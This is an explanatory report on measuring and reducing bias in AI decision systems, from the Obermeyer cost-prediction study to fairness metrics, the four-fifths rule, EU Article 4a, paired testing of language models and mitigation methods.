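- A badly chosen target: a hospital wants to find the patients who need most care, but its model predicts who will cost most.
- Different error rates across groups: a triage tool misses more emergencies among women than among men.
- The way staff use the output: a recruiter overrides low scores for men but accepts them for women.

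Deleting the protected trait fixes none of these problems. A badly chosen target is especially easy to miss because the model may predict it very well.

### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The best-known example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored roughly 200 million people a year.

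The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their diagnoses, test results and insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, Black and White patients with the same score should have been about equally ill.

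Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. They then simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

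The algorithm did not use race as an input. The researchers found the cause of the bias because they could also see what the algorithm predicted, which was each patient's total medical spending in the following year. It predicted spending well. At the median score, spending averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients. Probable reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treated Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

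To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all spending under the total-cost model but only 12.1% under the chronic-conditions model, so a health system that mainly wanted to save money might have preferred predicting cost.

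Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score level.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess to 7,758, or by 84%. This is strong evidence that the original target caused most of the bias, but the result comes from recalculating scores on existing data, so it does not show that more Black patients received care.

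The researchers later offered other organisations free help with removing bias from health-care algorithms, according to NIHCM, the foundation whose grant supported the study. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that he hoped developers would run basic audits before a product reached a patient. The choice of audit matters, because conventional validation would have approved the cost model, according to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* describes an assessment that would have caught the problem by checking what the target measures and for whom, then comparing scores with clinical need in each group. This is persuasive, although such a check is easier to design once the bias is known.

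A later paper, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, used a sample of only 1,024 patients to pick the least biased of the three targets. The 2019 study also relied on the industry's assumption that the sickest patients would benefit most from extra care. The more recent *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* found that people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, had fewer acute care visits when they were ranked for extra care by predicted benefit instead of predicted risk. Predicted need may therefore not be the ideal target either.

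Cost is still used as a yardstick. Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI Helps Managed Care Identify High-Risk Patients Sooner and More Precisely* (2025) reports as a success that AI models found 41% of high-cost patients, compared with 29% for older methods. Spending patterns still determine payments to Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the US programme for older people, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025).

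### Four ways of looking

An impact assessment is a structured review, usually done before launch, in which a team describes the system and its purpose, identifies possible harms, judges how likely and severe they are, and records what it will do about them. The team can see design documents and training data that outsiders cannot, so it has the best chance of catching a badly chosen target before the system affects anyone. But the team can list only the risks it thinks of, and the form may leave out important questions. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that the EU's version addresses rights only indirectly, through facts such as how often the deployer will use the system and on whom.

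Assessors can also tire of doing assessments. In interviews for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), one professional called fundamental rights assessments "just one more thing to do", and another worried about intruding on another team's work. Eight of 16 participants described combining these assessments with data protection assessments. Combining them saves effort, but a team used to looking for data leaks may not think to compare rejection rates between groups.

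Consultation brings in people who know what happens after the software produces its answer. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. The city's public algorithm register described the tool and recorded that the city had completed a data protection assessment and a fundamental rights assessment. Eight participants from the city's staff, ombudsman offices and civil society groups mapped how the whole process worked. Their maps helped the researchers identify hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including wrongful denial of benefits, deteriorating performance and no way to contest a wrong decision.

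This is good evidence that outsiders need more than a published summary to find the risks. It is weaker evidence against the assessments, because the comparison was with the register, and the full assessments may have covered the same hazards. The workshops also included no welfare claimants, only people who deal with them or speak for them.

Incident records show what has gone wrong elsewhere, including misuse that a design team would not imagine. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) found cases in the AI Incident Database that a team assessing a résumé screener should read, including those involving Workday's hiring software and the Austrian employment service's system. The paper classed both under stereotyping.

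These records are a poor guide to how common a harm is. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names reporting bias as a key limitation, and the press is more likely to cover a deepfake scam than a cashier who never got an interview. The reports also vary in detail, so *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which coded 1,331 incidents involving children by how the system failed, made no claims about cause.

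Complaints concern the organisation's own system and can reveal a problem that is too small or too local for the news. One rejected applicant can rarely prove bias, but if forty applicants aged over 50 complain about the same screening software, the employer has a pattern to investigate. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports uncover harms that central evaluations miss, and that somebody has to combine the reports before anyone can act on them. Complaints still don't cover people who never learn that software rejected them.

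### How well assessments find real problems

Developers record few risks voluntarily. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards, the short documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and most of those sections were unfilled templates. By the paper's figures, about 2% of all the cards contained real information on risk.

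Developers who described risks in their model cards concentrated on bias (44% of the risks mentioned) and technical failure (37%). Malicious use made up 4% of the risks they mentioned but 22% of the harms in the AI Incident Database. News coverage probably inflates the 22%, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that developers overlook malicious use. Many of these models are not high-impact systems and no law required the cards, so a mandatory assessment should do better.

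Outside auditors have found serious problems in AI systems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) report in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that their own organisation, Eticas, audited a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children for risk every month. The auditors tested five possible targets and found that the system used entry into a programme that separates children from their families as its target because the model could predict that best. Many children suffer severe abuse without ever entering such a programme. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had excluded them from training and testing. A careful assessment before launch could have found flaws like these.

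Eticas also carried out lighter assessments of thirteen systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, and found material risks in all of them. Auditors have an interest in showing that audits are worthwhile, but the detail of the child-welfare findings makes them credible. None of this work tracked whether the systems later caused harm, so it cannot show how many problems the assessors missed. The problems that assessors do find may still go unfixed. The institutions that commissioned the child-welfare audit never published it, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether anyone acted on its recommendations.

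### Where identification fails

A team cannot compare outcomes by a trait that nobody recorded. The developers of the child-welfare model deliberately left out indigenous status, but indigenous children still received higher risk scores than others, and the omission made the gap harder to monitor. The auditors recommended recording indigenous and migrant status but using them only for evaluation. Employers face the same difficulty with disability because many applicants prefer not to disclose it.

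Checking one trait at a time can miss a problem that affects a combination of traits, even when the data exist. In a Brazilian hospital, Eticas checked a tool that warns staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were correct 67.9% of the time for men but 39.3% for women, and it also missed a larger share of the women in danger than of the men. The difference between men and women was much smaller across all ages.

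Checking every combination of characteristics soon leaves too little data for each group. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status make 80 groups, so 2,000 applicants would average 25 per group. European companies get little help from the law in choosing which combinations to check because, according to Meding, it is an open question whether the EU's top court recognises discrimination that arises only from a combination.

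General-purpose models are hard to assess from the start because the developer of a large language model usually doesn't know what people will use it for. Without a stated use, nobody can list the people affected or trace the events that lead to a harm. A supermarket manager who pastes 400 applications into a chatbot and asks for the best 50 has created a hiring system that the chatbot's provider never assessed. The supermarket chain could work through the steps for that use itself, but it would have no access to the training data and might not know what the manager had done.

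## Measuring harm and bias, and deciding how much is too much

A risk register like the supermarket chain's can run to dozens of entries. Few organisations can work on all of them at once, so most have to judge how serious each risk is. For bias, that means measuring how differently a system treats people and deciding how large a difference is unacceptable.

### Probability and severity

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, retains this definition. The EDPS multiplies likelihood by impact. This works well for financial losses. If a billing error costs a customer €200 and affects one customer in 100, the expected loss is €2 per customer.

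Measuring harm in money works badly for rights. Suppose a hiring screener rejects a woman because of her sex, and a week later she finds a better-paid job. She has lost no wages, but the employer has still discriminated against her, and there is no agreed way to value that discrimination in euros. Meding notes that fundamental rights are neither absolute nor quantifiable, and that courts and regulators have to balance them case by case.

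The EDPS allows verbal grades because the measurements for a numerical assessment are often difficult to collect. Its sample grid has four levels of likelihood and four of severity, but it doesn't really multiply them. A very likely harm of very limited severity counts as a medium risk, while an unlikely harm of very significant severity counts as very high. That is reasonable for harms such as the loss of someone's home or liberty, but the rating then depends heavily on which severity label the team picks. The team should write down its reasons for the label, such as how long the harm lasts, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the person affected would find out in time to object.

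Probability is easier to measure, including the probability that a system makes a mistake about a member of one group rather than another.

### Comparing two groups

Suppose a screening tool assesses 8,000 applicants from group A and 2,000 from group B, and 40% of each group are qualified for the job.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 3,200 | 800 |
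| Passed by the tool | 2,400 | 420 |
| Passed and qualified | 2,080 | 360 |
| Passed but unqualified | 320 | 60 |

Four rates follow from these counts:

| Measure | Formula, for each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | passed ÷ applicants | 30% | 21% |
| True-positive rate | passed and qualified ÷ all qualified | 65% | 45% |
| False-positive rate | passed but unqualified ÷ all unqualified | 6.7% | 5% |
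| Precision | passed and qualified ÷ all passed | 87% | 86% |

The selection ratio is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70, and the difference in selection rates is 9 percentage points.

The vendor could truthfully tell customers that the people its tool passes are almost equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they come from. But a qualified applicant from group B has a 45% chance of passing, compared with 65% for one from group A. At group A's rate, 160 more qualified applicants from group B would have passed.

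Calibration applies to tools that give scores instead of a pass or fail. A score is calibrated if, among people who receive a score of *s*, a share *s* turn out to be qualified:

P(qualified | score = *s*, group A) = P(qualified | score = *s*, group B) = *s*

If a score is calibrated for both groups, 70% of the people who score 0.7 in each group should be qualified. Precision is a cruder version of the same idea, because it treats everyone above the cut-off alike.

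Employers tend to have the data to calculate precision, but precision hides the gap in this example. They find out whether the people they hired can do the job, but seldom whether the people they rejected could have done it. To estimate the true-positive rate, an employer could ask experienced recruiters to assess a random sample of all applications without seeing the scores. Selection rates can be calculated without judging who is qualified, so they can't distinguish a biased tool from a real difference in qualifications.

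The other measures are also reliable only if "qualified" is defined well. The hospital algorithm's scores looked fair when checked against spending but very unfair when checked against illness.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Because 40% of each group are qualified, all four rates can be the same for both groups. Group B's rates would match group A's if the tool passed 520 qualified and 80 unqualified applicants from group B.

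Now suppose that only 25% of group B are qualified, which is 500 people out of 2,000. The employer can still equalise some of the measures, but the others move apart:

| What the employer equalises | Passed from B (qualified + unqualified) | Selection rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, for comparison | – | 30% | 65% | 6.7% | 87% |
| Both error rates | 325 + 100 | 21% | 65% | 6.7% | 76% |
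| True-positive rate and precision | 325 + 50 | 19% | 65% | 3.3% | 87% |
| True-positive and selection rates | 325 + 275 | 30% | 65% | 18.3% | 54% |

A better design can't remove this conflict unless the resulting system makes no mistakes. Meding cites two proofs of this, by Chouldechova (2017) and by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016).

Chouldechova's result concerns pass-or-fail decisions. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified. The tool passes *p* × true-positive rate of the group correctly. For each correct pass there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong passes by the unqualified share, 1 − *p*, gives:

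false-positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × true-positive rate

If two groups have the same precision and the same true-positive rate but a different *p*, the first fraction differs and everything after it is the same. The false-positive rates must therefore differ, unless the tool passes no unqualified people.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved something similar for scores. They required calibration in each group and equal average scores across the two groups, both for qualified people and for unqualified people. Let *x* be the average score for unqualified people, *y* the average for qualified people, and *p* the share of a group that is qualified. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*. This gives *y* = 1 − 1.5*x* for a group with 40% qualified and *y* = 1 − 3*x* for a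 group with 25% qualified. Both equations hold only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means the tool makes no mistakes and scores every unqualified person at zero and every qualified person at one.

An organisation therefore has to choose which equality matters most, and that choice is best made by looking at who suffers from each kind of error. In emergency triage, the worst mistake is to miss a very ill patient, so the true-positive rate should come first. A fraud detector harms the honest claimants it flags, so the false-positive rate matters more. A lender has good reason to care about calibration, since a score that means a 5% risk of default for one group and 10% for another will misprice loans. In hiring, I expect most rejected applicants to care about the true-positive rate, because it shows whether a qualified person gets a fair chance.

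The organisation should make this choice before it sees the results. Meding describes "fairness hacking", in which someone picks whichever measure makes the algorithm look fair. The vendor in the example could do this by reporting precision.

The proofs are also easy to overuse as an excuse for gaps between groups. They rule out only exact equality, and the unavoidable gaps shrink as the groups' qualification rates get closer. Anyone who relies on the proofs also needs evidence that those rates differ, and that evidence may come from the same biased supervisor ratings used to train the model.

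### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical limit, the four-fifths rule, comes from US employment law. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work, federal agencies issued differing guidelines on the tests employers gave job applicants. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other agencies agreed on one set, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) traces the rule to this document.

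Under the rule, an employer divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the result is below four-fifths, or 0.80, the agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact and expect the employer to validate the procedure by showing that it measures or predicts job performance. The screening tool's ratio of 0.70 is below this threshold. EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification* describes the test as a rule of thumb for drawing the agencies' attention to serious discrepancies and states that it is not a legal definition.

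The same document shows why a ratio above 0.80 is not a safe harbour. Suppose an employer rejects everyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic White people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies would find adverse impact. When an employer accepts nearly everyone, comparing rejection rates shows a disparity much more clearly than comparing selection rates.

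A ratio below 0.80 does not prove discrimination either. If an employer hires three of 20 men and one of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, but with so few hires the gap could easily be due to chance. In a larger example from the EEOC, an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants and three of 20 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. If one of those jobs had gone to a Black applicant instead of a White one, the selection rate would have been higher for Black applicants than for White applicants.

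Courts have never adopted the rule as their test. Raghavan and Kim describe the three-step process that courts follow. First, the plaintiff uses statistics to show that a practice disproportionately excludes a group. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that meets the employer's needs. A ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for the first step, where judges usually look for statistical significance.

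The rule is a particularly poor target for developers. The screening tool's vendor could raise the ratio to 0.80 by passing 60 more applicants from group B, all of them unqualified. The true-positive rate for group B would stay at 45%, and precision would fall to 75%. Rejecting another 300 people from group A would also raise the ratio to 0.80, without helping anyone in group B. Raghavan and Kim raise this concern about gaming. They recommend that developers combine selection rates with other measures, since developers can run tests during development that become impossible later.

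The rule also doesn't cover age or disability discrimination, which the Guidelines exclude (EEOC, 2024). Employers don't have to compare subgroups such as Black women and White men. If the hiring process as a whole shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually won't examine its parts, so a biased screener could go unnoticed if interviewers happened to favour the group it disadvantaged.

### The attack on the Guidelines

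The rule may soon lose its official status. OPM has already dropped the Guidelines, following the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). In that opinion of 9 June, the US Justice Department's legal advisers argue that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because holding employers liable for unequal results, without regard to their likely intent, pushes them to make decisions based on race. They cite New Haven's fire department, which risked liability if it used a promotion exam on which White firefighters had done better. It threw out the results instead, and in 2009 the Supreme Court held that doing so was itself unlawful discrimination.

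The argument has some force against an employer that adjusts its decisions by race until a ratio reaches 0.80. It is much weaker against measurement, because an employer that learns its screener misses qualified people in group B can fix how the screener treats career gaps for everyone.

The opinion did not change the statute or repeal the Guidelines. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* pointed out that private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warned that the opinion did not free employers to stop monitoring their selection tools. But the EEOC has sent a proposed repeal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda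 projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep applying the Guidelines.

### How much is too much

No single number can determine whether a gap is acceptable. A ratio of 0.85 might be the best anyone can achieve for a demanding job with few qualified applicants, but inexcusable if a slightly different cut-off would remove the gap.

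Comparing a procedure with the available alternatives is a better way to judge whether a gap is too large. Under the Guidelines, employers choosing between two procedures of substantially equal validity should use the one with less adverse impact. By that standard, a gap is too large if another method would work about as well and produce a smaller gap. Even the Office of Legal Counsel keeps a version of this test, although it puts the burden of proof on the person suing and requires evidence that the alternative is equally effective. The test suits software because a developer can train several versions of a model and compare them on the same applicants, which would have been hard for an employer to do with written exams in 1978.

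Every available tool might be bad, so in addition to the comparison, an organisation needs a limit beyond which it won't use the system at all, expressed as a number of people. In the screening example, each percentage point of group B's true-positive rate represents eight qualified applicants. A manager who sets a maximum gap of five points accepts that the tool may reject up to 40 qualified people from group B who would have passed at group A's rate. At the current gap of 20 points, it rejects 160. Technical standards largely leave such limits to the provider, so the organisation should record who chose the limit and why.

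### When nobody has recorded the trait

All of these measures require the organisation to know who belongs to which group, and often it does not. In the United States it may soon know less, because EEOC (2026) proposed in July to end the reports in which employers count their staff by race and sex.

The most direct solution is to ask applicants which group they belong to. The form should be voluntary, kept away from recruiters, and part of the application itself, because people who have just been rejected may not bother to answer. Suppose everyone in group A replies, but group B's replies come from all 420 of its successful applicants and only half of its 1,580 rejected ones. Group B's selection rate will appear to be 35% instead of 21%, and the tool will seem to favour group B when it actually disadvantages it. Under the Guidelines, the agencies may also infer adverse impact from an employer's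 failure to keep records if a group is underrepresented in the job.

Another option is to infer the trait. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a common method in the United States, starts with the racial make-up of people in the census who share the applicant's surname, then updates it with the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood to give a probability for each group. The method can't infer disability, and it is less accurate for surnames that are common in several groups and for people who took a spouse's name.

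Errors in assigning people to groups usually make bias look smaller. Suppose a method wrongly puts 40% of group B into group A and 10% of group A into group B. It classifies 84% of applicants correctly, and its group totals of 8,000 and 2,000 are correct. But the measured selection rates are 29.1% and 24.6%, so the selection ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.85, and a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

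An organisation can correct for this if it knows the error rates, for example from a sample of applicants who stated their ethnicity. Here the sample would show that 60% of the people labelled B belong to B, and 90% of those labelled A belong to A. The organisation can then solve two equations to get the true pass rates of 30% and 21%. The correction assumes that mislabelled people pass at the same rate as the rest of their group, which is often doubtful. People are easiest to classify correctly in segregated neighbourhoods, and if the screener marks down those postcodes, the inferred data will exaggerate the gap instead.

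### Sensitive data under Article 4a

European data protection law also makes bias harder to measure, because it restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so an employer can compare men and women under the ordinary rules, but it needs a specific legal basis to compare people by ethnicity or disability.

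The EU created a broader one in 2026. Article 4a of the AI Act came with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI, may do the same if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Six conditions apply to all of them:

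- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits prevent re-use, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
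- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) suggests this could give companies a clearer route to testing for discrimination in recruitment, credit, insurance and triage. I think that is right, but two of the safeguards will make this testing harder. The ban on sharing makes it hard for the supermarket chain, which has the applicants' data, to work with the vendor, which understands the model. On a strict reading, it would also keep the data from an outside auditor. Because the data must be deleted early, an organisation that corrects a bias in March may have no individual data left in September to check the correction. It could keep the totals for each group, which are enough to calculate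 a selection ratio, but it would have to collect fresh data for any new analysis.

Article 4a also permits bias testing by deployers without requiring it. A company that would rather not know can leave the data uncollected.

### Testing language models

When a language model sorts applications into pass and fail, the formulas above apply to it as they do to any other screener. But developers also want to test a model before it has any real applicants, and the usual method is a paired test. The tester gives the model two copies of a résumé that differ only in a name or a stated trait, such as a wheelchair user's membership of a sports club. Any consistent difference in the answers must come from that change.

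Good paired tests use many résumés and many names, since one name may suggest age or social class as well as ethnicity. They also run identical copies of résumés through the model, because language models can give different answers to the same question. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the model passes both versions 270 times, only the version with a group A name 50 times, and only the version with a group B name 30 times. The pass rates are 32% for group A and 30% for group B, but the two versions got different results in 80 pairs. The tester needs the identical copies to know how many of those differences were random.

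A paired test finds only bias that the changed detail triggers. The hospital algorithm would have passed, since race was not among its inputs. A résumé screener that penalises career gaps would also pass a test that swapped male and female names, while still rejecting more women. So a paired test can't replace a comparison of real outcomes.

Developers often rely on bias benchmarks, which are fixed sets of short questions that check, for example, whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman. The scores are easy to compare, but a benchmark may test something quite unlike the job the model will eventually do.

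There is little good evidence that benchmarks predict bias in real use. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared standard tests of gender and occupation bias with longer, more realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, describing user personas and producing English-language exercises. Models that did well on the standard tests were not reliably less biased in the realistic tasks. This is a strong reason not to choose a résumé screener by its benchmark score, although the study covers only one kind of stereotype and no hiring decisions, so it can't show that every benchmark is useless.

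Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models on hiring decisions. In simple paired tests, an instruction not to discriminate seemed to remove the models' bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, the models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, a bias many testers would not have thought to look for. Developers have since replaced these models, and newer ones may behave differently. But because a few lines of ordinary context changed the result, an employer should run paired tests with the exact instructions, job descriptions and cut-offs it plans to use, and repeat them whenever one of these changes.

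## Measures that reduce bias and harm, and what tests show about them

An organisation that has measured a gap and judged it too large can change the data, the training, the output, how it uses the system, or the human checks around it. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of 341 publications, sorts the technical methods by whether they act before, during or after training. That timing affects who can apply them. The supermarket chain, for example, can't retrain the résumé screener it bought, but it can change the cut-off.

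### Changing the data or the training

Reweighting makes some training examples count for more than others, until the protected trait and the outcome are statistically unrelated in the weighted data. Each example gets a weight:

weight = share expected if trait and outcome were unrelated ÷ share observed

Suppose women are 40% of past applicants and the employer hired 30% of all applicants. If sex made no difference to hiring, hired women would be 40% × 30% = 12% of applicants. If they are only 8%, each hired woman counts as 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 people.

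Reweighting requires the developer to know the protected trait, such as sex, for everyone in the training data, but the finished model can score applicants without it. Reweighting doesn't correct false labels. If supervisors underrated good female employees, those ratings stay wrong and only their weight changes. The balance achieved in the training data may also not hold for new people, as Amsterdam found when it piloted a reweighted welfare model.

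Better labels deal with the cause. The hospital algorithm's manufacturer removed most of the bias by changing what the model predicted, without using race to score anyone. But somebody has to collect the new labels. For example, an employer might have to give recent hires a work test and have assessors mark it without knowing who took it.

A developer who controls the training can instead add a penalty for unequal results to the quantity that training minimises:

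total = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. Raising λ produces a model with a smaller gap and usually more errors. A fairness constraint instead sets a maximum gap, and training aims to maximize accuracy within that limit. Either way, the developer must choose which gap to reduce, and the others may grow.

### Moving the cut-off

A deployer can also change how it uses the model's scores without changing the model. The screening tool from the earlier example passes 30% of group A and 21% of group B. Suppose the employer lowers the cut-off for group B only, so that 100 more of that group's 2,000 applicants pass, and 75 of those 100 are qualified.

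| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2,400 | 420 | 520 |
| Passed and qualified | 2,080 | 360 | 435 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 21% | 26% |
| True-positive rate | 65% | 45% | 54% |
| False-positive rate | 6.7% | 5% | 7.1% |
| Precision | 87% | 86% | 84% |

The selection ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.87, which clears the four-fifths rule. The 75 qualified people gain a chance they would have had under a fairer tool, but 25 unqualified people also pass, so the employer has 100 more applications to read. If qualified applicants from group B passed at group A's rate, another 85 of them would pass. The gap in true-positive rates is nearly 11 percentage points, more than double the five-point limit the manager considered earlier.

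Group A loses nothing at this stage if the employer reads all 2,920 applications. If the employer has time for only the original 2,820, it must drop 100 people from group A, presumably those who only just passed, and some of them will be qualified. The ratio then reaches 0.90. Even if the employer reads every application, applicants from group A face more competition at interview because the number of jobs is fixed.

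Reranking does the same to an ordered list. If recruiters read only the top 50, the software could move group B applicants up until they hold ten of those places, in line with their share of applicants. Each applicant moved into the top 50 displaces another.

### When the correction is itself discrimination

With separate cut-offs, two applicants with the same score can get different results because of their group. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has prohibited employment-related tests from using different cut-off scores based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin since Congress amended it in 1991. If a court treated the screener as such a test, the employer in the example would be breaking the law by using separate cut-offs to reduce bias.

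EU law allows more positive action, but not automatic preference. In 1995 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that gave women unconditional priority over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later it accepted a similar rule that allowed a man's individual circumstances to outweigh the preference. A fixed lower cut-off is closer to the Bremen rule. Article 4a of the AI Act probably doesn't make such a cut-off lawful, because it permits processing sensitive data to correct bias but doesn't permit treating applicants differently. AIDA's exception for outputs that reduce a group's disadvantage might have allowed more.

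A serious argument for separate cut-offs is that if the tool underrates people in group B, a single cut-off holds them to a higher standard. But the employer would have to prove by how much the tool underrates them, and it has no performance data on the people it rejected.

The safer course is to use the trait to find the fault and then fix it for everyone. If the screener marks applicants down for career gaps, the employer can have the vendor remove that penalty for men and women alike. In the New Haven firefighters case, the US Supreme Court accepted that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. Reweighting and training penalties fall in between, since the developer uses the trait in training but the model does not have to use it to score anyone. Courts have not settled how much that difference matters.

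### Why deleting the trait seldom works

Deleting the protected trait avoids the legal problem but rarely removes the bias, because other information in the data is correlated with that trait. The hospital algorithm was biased even though it never used race. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of US census data in which 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. Earlier researchers had found that ignoring the protected trait left models about as unfair as before.

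Language models are especially good at picking up such signals. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 neutral résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore. They then made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and both sexes, but no names. Models asked to guess the applicant's background scored 0.93 to 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.91 to 0.98 for sex, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers removed the languages, one model's ethnicity score fell from 0.97 to 0.13.

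Across 18 models, hiring choices favoured résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, although the résumés for each job had identical qualifications. The researchers chose stereotypical details, such as mosque volunteering and Bharatanatyam dance, so models would probably infer ethnicity and gender less accurately from ordinary résumés. Still, removing only names leaves many other details from which a model could infer them. Removing languages as well would hide a relevant skill for some jobs, such as a cashier in a multilingual city.

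### How often the statistical methods work

Chen and colleagues also ran the broadest comparison of mitigation methods up to that time. They applied 17 methods to eight prediction tasks with seven kinds of model, using public data on income, reoffending, credit, bank marketing and medical care, and repeated each run 50 times. The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases, averaged over four measures, and significantly reduced predictive performance in 53%. In a separate analysis of the trade-off between fairness and performance, both got worse in 25% of cases.

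None of the methods tested was best in more than 30% of scenarios. Reweighting either improved both fairness and performance or achieved a good trade-off between them in 77% of cases, and made both worse in 12%. A method that adjusts calibrated scores after training made both worse in 68% of cases.

The results also depended on the measure used. One method, tuned to equalise selection rates, worsened both accuracy and the gap in selection rates in 1.3% of runs, but worsened both accuracy and the gap in error rates in 22.6%. A developer who reports only the gap that the method targets will therefore tend to report favourable results. The study used benchmark data, some of it from 1994, and corrected for one trait at a time, so its percentages can't predict how well a method will work in a real hiring system, but they are a good reason to test any method on the task at hand.

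Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, tested several of these methods on AMAS, a system that Austria's public employment service designed to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. The service planned to use the predictions to help caseworkers decide who should get support such as training. People with good prospects would get less help. The country's data protection authority prohibited AMAS in 2020, and the employment service challenged the decision in court.

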